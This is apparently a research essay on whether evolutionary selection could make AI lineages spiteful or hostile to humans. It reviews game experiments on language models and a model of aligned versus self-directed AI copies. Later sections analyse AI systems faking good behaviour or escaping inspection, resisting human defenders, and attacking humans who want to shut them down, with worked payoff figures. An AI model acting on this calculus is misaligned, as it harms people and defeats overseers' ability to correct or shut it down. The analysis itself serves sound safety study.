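A less spiteful AI might also be easier to exploit. Others may offer 40% to an AI they know will refuse any smaller share, even when refusing leaves it with nothing, but only 1% to an AI they know will accept anything. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already settled on a strategy. They also think their remedies would matter most for an AI whose goals had already gone wrong, and that people would have less reason to mind if others exploited such an AI. They judge that reducing spite is "moderately more likely"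 to do good than harm.

They are less sure that developers could reduce it at all. If the motives an AI forms early in training shape its final goals, removing rewards for harm at that stage might help, but only if developers can predict how those motives will develop. If early motives don't matter, developers would have to rely on the overall training objective, and an AI could still learn to behave well in training while pursuing other goals.

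### Evidence from language models

The most direct test would train the same agents to maximise either their own score or their lead over others, then check which of them still harm others when doing so no longer benefits them. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The Center on Long-Term Risk has moved to a related question. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses on how traits such as spitefulness and sadism emerge in the characters that language models adopt. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), one theme of this work is that models trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour can become malicious more generally, which is relevant to faulty generalisation but not to relative scoring.

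The nearest experiment on costly harm tested existing models. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight language models choose how many points they and another model would receive. One of their games had these options:

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

A model that cared only about its own points would choose A. A model that maximized G − βGᵀ, its own points minus β times the other player's, should switch to B when β exceeds 1/6, to C above 2/3 and to D above 3/4. The models chose first with no information about the competition, again after learning whether they were ahead or behind, and a third time after seeing what the other player had supposedly chosen.

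Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that hurt the other model badly, even when this left it worse off. In a game with different payoffs, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after an aggressive move. Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B.

Option B is hard to interpret. It leaves the model 1 point worse off and the other 6 points worse off, which could be mild spite, but a model might also choose it to avoid falling behind. Ramamoorthy and colleagues suggest that Claude's and DeepSeek's ethical explanations may hide a competitive motive, yet they call Mistral-Small cooperative for reliably choosing B in another game. The prompts also presented the task as an evaluation, which may have encouraged the models to compete. The experiment shows that some models will give up points to harm a rival when prompted in this way, but it doesn't show where the tendency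 came from.

Other studies find more generosity. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) report that most language models prefer equal splits and seem to dislike inequality more than people typically do in experiments, though changing the prompt can alter this. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of models with people and finds that the models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium. But the review found no such comparison for contests in which everyone pays to compete and only one wins, and a comparison of that kind would reveal more about spite.

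Thinking longer may make models less willing to give up points to harm others. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a game in which a model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from a partner who failed to share. Across the paper's games, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperate less but also punish less. This makes sense if they are trying to maximise their own points, since a model loses 6 by punishing. If they were trying to beat the partner, punishing would gain them 24 points relative to the partner, and better reasoning might make them punish more.

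Competition can also bring out hostile behaviour that barely disadvantages the model engaging in it. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models competing in debates became less aggressive when a fair judge assessed their answers. Raising the number of debaters from four to ten made no significant difference. The threshold of n − 1 applies only to harm that also disadvantages whoever inflicts it, so the number of rivals may matter little when the harm is just an aggressive remark.

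*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites a 2025 study by El and Zou in which agents trained to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting behaved more harmfully. It also cites an experiment in which agents that rewrote their own instructions learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. Both results support the view that competition can teach harmful behaviour, but winning a contract by deception is selfish harm, and neither result establishes that agents would accept a loss to make a competitor lose more.

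### Rewarding agents for their relatives' success

Developers can also build relatedness directly into the reward. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each agent a list of artificial genes. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes the two shared. If two agents had three of four genes in common, each agent's reward included 75% of the other's payoff.

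The first experiment used 64 agents, one for each combination of six genes with two variants each. Every agent played the prisoner's dilemma with every other and learned by trial and error how to treat each one. It could recognise its opponents but couldn't see their genes. Agents learned to cooperate when Hamilton's rule favoured it, with relatedness measured as the fraction of genes they shared. If the benefit is twice the cost, for example, an agent should cooperate with opponents that share at least four of its six genes. When agents were rewarded only for their own payoffs, they all defected.

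In the second experiment, agents could not tell their opponents apart. Rosseau and colleagues placed them in eight communities of eight genetically identical agents and varied how many links ran between communities. Cooperation was more common when most links stayed within a community and when its benefit was large compared with what the cooperator gave up. Fewer agents cooperated without the added reward, but some still did.

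These results are unsurprising because the reward has Hamilton's rule built in. The experiments show that agents can learn to follow the rule, but they don't show that selection would produce this behavior.

This reward never favours harm for its own sake. The weights run from 0 to 1, so an opponent's loss either lowers the agent's reward or leaves it unchanged. Towards an agent with no genes in common, the reward produces indifference, not hostility. Evolutionary relatedness can be negative because it subtracts the population average. In the first experiment, two agents share half their genes on average, counting each agent's similarity to itself. The table applies both kinds of weight to the act that costs 1 point and destroys 3:

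| Genes shared, out of 6 | Other agents | Original weight | Reward for harming | Weight relative to average | Reward for harming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.17 | −1.5 | −0.67 | +1 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.33 | −2 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.67 | −3 | 0.33 | −2 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.83 | −3.5 | 0.67 | −3 |

Each agent would gain by harming seven of the other 63 if the average were subtracted, but would not gain by harming any of them under the original weights.

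Scarcity could still make agents attack each other under the original weights. In Rosseau and colleagues' example, agents of types B and C share only 20% of their genes and would probably learn to fight when resources run short. If a B agent destroys a C agent and another B takes its place, the attacker's reward falls by 0.2 for the loss and rises by 1 for the replacement. Rosseau and colleagues planned to test this in Neural MMO, a simulated world where agents gather food, fight and reproduce, but in their two experiments resources weren't scarce and agents couldn't attack one another.

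## Whether AI lineages would evolve to harm humans

Relatedness in Hamilton's rule compares members of one population that compete to pass on alternative variants. Humans don't belong to the population in which AI variants compete. Carrying no part of any AI model's weights therefore doesn't make them an AI lineage's least related rivals, or the ones that selection would most favour harming.

### Why relatedness to humans is not negative

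A lineage with 30% of all AI copies has a relatedness of −0.43 to copies that lack its variant. This relatedness is negative because the copies that replace a rival are more likely to carry the lineage's variant than the rival was. The formula doesn't apply to humans, although entering a zero chance of sharing the variant would also give −0.43. When a human has fewer children, other humans' children make up more of the next generation, and none of them carry the variant either.

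Price's equation leads to the same conclusion, because it compares only carriers with non-carriers. Humans are in neither group, so harming them affects selection only if it changes how many copies the AIs leave.

In the earlier example, a lineage with 300 of 1,000 copies lost one copy to destroy three rivals, and its share rose to 30.02%. If it instead loses one copy harming humans and nothing else changes, its share falls to 29.93% (299 of 999 copies), however many people that copy harmed.

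*Xenorhabdus* bacteria help kill insects and rival strains of their own species, but negative relatedness can explain only the attacks on rival strains. The insects provide food, and the bacteria do not compete with them to pass on variants of the same genes.

### Who gets the resources

Humans use electricity, land and computers that could support AI copies. Suppose the lineage loses one copy while displacing some humans, and this releases enough resources for ten new copies. The outcome depends on who gets them:

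| What happens to the resources | Lineage's copies | All AI copies | Lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None become available | 299 | 999 | 29.93% |
| All AI copies compete for them equally | about 302 | 1,009 | 29.93% |
| The lineage keeps enough for four copies | 303 | 1,009 | 30.03% |
| The lineage keeps everything | 309 | 1,009 | 30.62% |

In the second case, the lineage grows by about two copies, but its share falls because the other lineages gain seven copies without losing any. More resources wouldn't prevent this fall. If the resources supported 1,000 new copies and every AI copy competed for them equally, the lineage's share would still be 29.93%.

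To increase its share, the lineage must get more than its proportional part of the freed resources. If it has share p, loses c copies and frees room for b new ones, it must fill more than pb + (1 − p)c of the new places. Here p is 0.3, c is 1 and b is 10, so it must fill more than 3.7 of the ten places.

Selection can favour costly harm to humans when the attacker's lineage gains the resources taken. This is selfish harm by the lineage, although the copy lost in the attack is sacrificed to benefit other members. The humans' loss does not itself benefit the lineage. If an attack captures ten machines, the lineage would gain just as much by finding ten unused ones. By contrast, harming a rival AI lineage raises the attacker's share of the population even if no new copies replace the ones the rival lost.

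Some kinds of harm make it easier than others for an AI lineage to keep the gains to itself. A copy that takes over a company's server can run on that server, and one that steals money can spend it on more computing power. But an attack that reduced a city's demand for electricity would make power cheaper for every AI lineage and for the remaining human customers. I therefore expect selection to favour seizing particular assets much more than attacking humans in general.

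AI copies could also deprive humans of resources without attacking them. Suppose a region has 1,000 units of electricity, of which humans use 900 and AI copies use 100. If the AI copies' use grows by 10% per generation and they can always outbid humans, they will use all of it within 25 generations. A lineage that left some electricity for humans would lose share to lineages that didn't, so selection could remove restraint without favouring hostility.

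### Kinship and reciprocity

A common evolutionary argument about AI risk is that the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature wouldn't protect humans. Kin selection favours helping relatives, and AI systems have no human relatives. They resemble one another far more than they resemble us, so they might favour one another at our expense. Reciprocity, in which individuals help those who can help them in return, would protect humans only while humans had something to offer, and highly capable AI systems might eventually have little use for human help.

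The lack of kinship between AI lineages and humans removes one reason for AIs to help humans. But when relatedness is zero, Hamilton's rule counts only the effect on the actor's own fitness, so selection opposes harming humans, as well as helping them, whenever doing so lowers that fitness.

The argument that AI systems would side with one another also treats them as a single family. If three lineages are equally common, each has negative relatedness to two-thirds of all AI copies. Selection then favours harming other AIs more strongly than harming humans. It might even favour helping humans against a rival, for example by telling a company's security staff where the rival's copies are hidden.

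Kinship with humans wouldn't guarantee that AI lineages would treat them well. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes transmissible cancers, which began as an animal's own cells and now spread between animals as independent lineages. One of them infects Tasmanian devils. These cancers descend from the species they harm, but they reproduce separately from their hosts.

Shared reproduction may therefore matter more than shared ancestry. Rainey considers a future in which AI lineages copy themselves and form partnerships with humans, as different microbes once combined to form complex cells. If cooperation increased the reproductive success of both sides, their interests could align. If their interests diverged, the partnership would need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners to survive. He also considers AI systems that parents pass on to their children, generation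 after generation, as part of the children's development. An AI lineage that could spread only this way would lose descendants by harming the family that carried it. Current language models fit neither description, because they persist and receive updates without reproducing independently.

The point about reciprocity is stronger. Once humans have nothing to offer, reciprocity gives AI systems no reason to help them. That would leave AI systems indifferent to humans rather than hostile, but indifference offers little protection if both need the same electricity. The risk therefore depends on how long AI systems would need humans and whether that dependence would favour good behaviour.

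### Dependence on human repairs

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this dependence mathematically. In each generation, an "aligned" copy spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" copy puts everything into making more copies. Aligned copies normally leave fewer descendants.

Healthier and richer humans can build more data centres, but Lo and Zhao show that this isn't enough for selection to favour aligned copies if every AI lineage can use the new data centres. As with harm, suppose a lineage gives up one copy to help humans, who then build room for ten more. If all AI copies compete equally for that room, the lineage again ends up with about 302 of 1,009 copies, a smaller share than before. Selection opposes giving up copies for a benefit that all lineages share in proportion to their numbers, whether the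 act helps humans or harms them.

Helping humans therefore has to give the helper's lineage a benefit that other lineages don't get. In the model, that benefit is repair after a disaster. Copies share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable all of them at once. Such a failure happens in each generation with probability p. Humans then restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If humans can tell the two apart, being aligned improves a lineage's chance of being restored.

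Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations, serving humans uses 10% of a copy's resources, humans never misjudge a copy, and copies can't recover without human help. A lineage with no aligned copies dies out at the first failure, while one with only aligned copies survives but grows slowly between failures. The best share of aligned copies is the failure rate divided by the fraction of resources used to serve humans (p/c), or 20%. After 100 generations with two failures, a lineage with this mixture would be about 170 times as large as one that started at the same size with only aligned copies, and between three and four times as large as one with 5% aligned copies.

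Human mistakes reduce the benefit of this insurance, and so does an AI lineage's ability to repair itself. Let h be the lineage's own capacity for recovery divided by the capacity that humans provide. The aligned share that selection favours is then

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. With the same values of p and c, it gives:

| Accuracy of human judgement (s) | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of human capacity | Self-repair at 20% |
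|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours no aligned copies if human judgement is less than about 85.5% accurate, even when the lineage depends on humans completely. It also favours none if the lineage can repair itself at least about 20% as well as humans can, even when human judgement is perfect. An AI lineage could therefore stop serving humans long before it stopped needing them.

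Rewards in normal times could work better than repairs. Suppose humans give the copies they judge to be aligned extra resources worth a fraction B of a copy's normal output. Selection favours a fully aligned lineage if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

which Lo and Zhao compare to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human judgement taking the place of relatedness. At 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Humans can thus give AI lineages a reason to help them without any kinship, provided that the reward goes mainly to those that help.

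### How the protection could disappear

An AI lineage could invest in its own backups. If accuracy is 95%, each copy restored by humans is worth one new copy, and serving humans takes 10% of the lineage's resources, then each unit of resources spent on humans yields nine units of recovery. Selection favours serving humans if a unit spent on backups yields less than that, and spending nothing on humans if it yields more. A small improvement in backup technology could therefore end the service abruptly.

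Dependence can also weaken without any new technology. Suppose humans can do only a fixed amount of repair work, and an AI population quadruples. Each copy then gets a quarter as much human help. If self-repair was originally 5% of human capacity, it is now 20%, and the aligned share that selection favours falls from 15.1% to 0.4%, even with perfect judgement. This loss becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human repairs. If it can't, later failures may shrink the population until human help is valuable again. The argument applies better to hardware repairs than to software patches, since one patch can fix every copy.

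Humans may also stop checking how AI systems behave. Checking takes effort, while everyone may benefit from the better behaviour that results. Lo and Zhao model humans as having a heritable tendency either to check or to treat all AI systems alike. If both types benefit equally, those who don't check have more children, and checking disappears. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it to change how AI lineages behave.

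This is the least convincing part of the model as a forecast. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, and people don't need to inherit a habit of checking AI systems when a government can employ inspectors. The underlying problem could still arise among companies or countries if each preferred to let the others pay for inspections. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complicated than their two types of human.

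At present, humans have more direct control, since they decide which systems run. But harsher penalties don't always favour better behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, inspectors misjudge 10% of systems. Serving humans reduces a system's descendants by 10%, faking good behaviour by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. A penalty that removes between about 12% and 56% of a condemned system's descendants favours real service, while a smaller one favours ignoring the inspectors. A larger penalty favours faking, because honest systems lose too many descendants to mistaken judgements.

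Good behaviour established through control may not last once the control ends. Suppose humans then treat all copies alike, and serving humans leaves a fully aligned lineage with 5% fewer copies each generation than a self-directed one. After 50 AI generations, the aligned lineage's size relative to the self-directed one falls to about 8% of what it was. Lo and Zhao treat 50 AI generations as a plausible number for one human generation. The change can be much slower where humans still favour aligned copies. In simulations of three such cases, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to its final mixture, so observers could mistake a slow decline for lasting stability.

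### Whether dependence would be enough

Selection may favour some service to humans, but less than humans need to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned copies increase human population growth, that self-directed copies reduce it, and that both effects strengthen as the ratio of AI copies to humans rises. If these effects can grow without limit, an AI population with 20% aligned copies is sustainable for humans only if each aligned copy does at least four times as much good as a self-directed copy does harm.

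Complete dependence on humans for repair provides a further safeguard. When humans decline, they can repair less, so failures destroy more of the AI population. The AI population then does less harm, which gives humans a chance to recover. Under the model's assumptions, an AI population that can't repair itself therefore can't drive humans to extinction. Self-repair removes this safeguard. In one set of 1,000 simulations with self-repair, all starting from the same conditions, the aligned share reached the level humans needed within ten human generations in only 52% of runs. The outcome depended on when the failures happened.

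No AI lineage in the model gains anything from human losses as such. Even where humans die out, self-directed copies have only put their own growth first. Most of the harm to humans in the model comes from the assumption that this reduces human numbers. Lo and Zhao do not derive that assumption from any account of how the copies and humans compete for land, food or energy.

The protective effect of repairs depends on another questionable assumption, that copies in a lineage choose independently whether to serve humans, which allows the lineage to keep 20% of its copies aligned. But identical programs may all make the same choice. An appendix to the paper shows that selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the same 2% chance of failure and 10% cost, selection favours full alignment only if humans are right more than 99.4% of the time, even if the lineage can't repair itself.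 If human judgement is perfect, self-repair at just 0.6% of human capacity is enough to make selection favour no alignment. Developers could avoid this all-or-nothing outcome by having copies choose at random or by assigning them different roles.

These results come from a model, and Lo and Zhao call its thresholds "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts". For instance, nobody has measured how often a failure disables every copy of a lineage, because no record of such failures exists. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. With no self-repair and no rewards, the aligned share was high enough for humans in only 2.4% of cases. Adding a 20% reward in normal times raised this to 36.4%. The percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of human survival, but the difference suggests that rewards in normal times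 may matter more than help in rare emergencies.

### Conflict without kinship

The same reasoning can make it worthwhile for an AI system to harm humans who stand in its way, even when it also loses something by doing so. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* (Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani, 2024) develops a theory of such conflicts for people and other organisms. It replaces relatedness with a "stake", which measures how much one individual gains or loses when another does well. The stake can be negative between strangers. It can also change with the situation, as it does for two footballers who play for the same club but different national teams.

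An individual should accept a loss to harm another if its stake in the other is more negative than its own loss divided by the other's loss. Suppose an AI system can give up one unit of resources to destroy three of an operator's. The system gains from the attack if each unit the operator loses eventually returns more than a third of a unit to the system, perhaps because the operator was using those resources to restrict it. Stewart and colleagues call this interdependent spite because the act itself harms both sides. Under the stricter definition based on lifetime fitness, it is selfish harm if the attacker ends up with more surviving copies as a result.

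The theory covers reasoning and learning as well as natural selection, but selection among lineages still depends on who else benefits. Suppose human defenders are about to remove 10% of all AI copies. If a lineage with 300 of the 1,000 copies does nothing, it will have 270 of 900, which is still 30%. If it loses one copy to stop the defenders, it will have 299 of 999. It has saved 29 copies, but its share has fallen slightly because the other lineages have kept 70 copies without losing any. Resisting humans who threaten all AI systems is therefore a public good among AI lineages, just as keeping AI systems in check can be a public good among humans.

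If the defenders remove copies of only that lineage, selection favours resistance, which leaves the lineage with 29.9% of copies. Doing nothing leaves it with 270 of 970, or 27.8%. This complicates the case for judging AI lineages individually. Well-behaved lineages gain a positive stake in the humans who reward them, but penalties aimed at a badly behaved lineage give it a negative stake in the humans who impose them.

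Selfish harm can escalate in this way. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a motorist who leaves the engine running to stay comfortable while parked. The pollution harms others, but the motorist gains nothing from their discomfort. If protesters then accept a loss to punish motorists, the motorists may see them as opponents and accept a loss to harm them in return. Some American drivers have spent thousands of dollars modifying diesel engines to emit more smoke. An AI lineage that displaced humans merely by expanding could likewise enter a damaging conflict with them once they began to restrict it.

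Scarcity and local competition tend to make stakes negative, because one side's gain is more likely to be the other's loss. But people often overestimate how negative their stakes are, especially when they judge a whole group at once. An AI system could make the same mistake about humans. Suppose it has a stake of +0.2 in the 80% of humans who maintain it and −1 in the 20% who want to shut it down. Its average stake is −0.04, which is too close to zero to justify giving up one unit of its own to destroy three units belonging to a randomly chosen human. If it wrongly believes that half of all humans want to shut it down, it will estimate the average at −0.4 and conclude that attacking any of them is worthwhile. If it could judge each human accurately, it would have reason to attack only the 20%, and a credible promise not to shut it down could remove even that reason.
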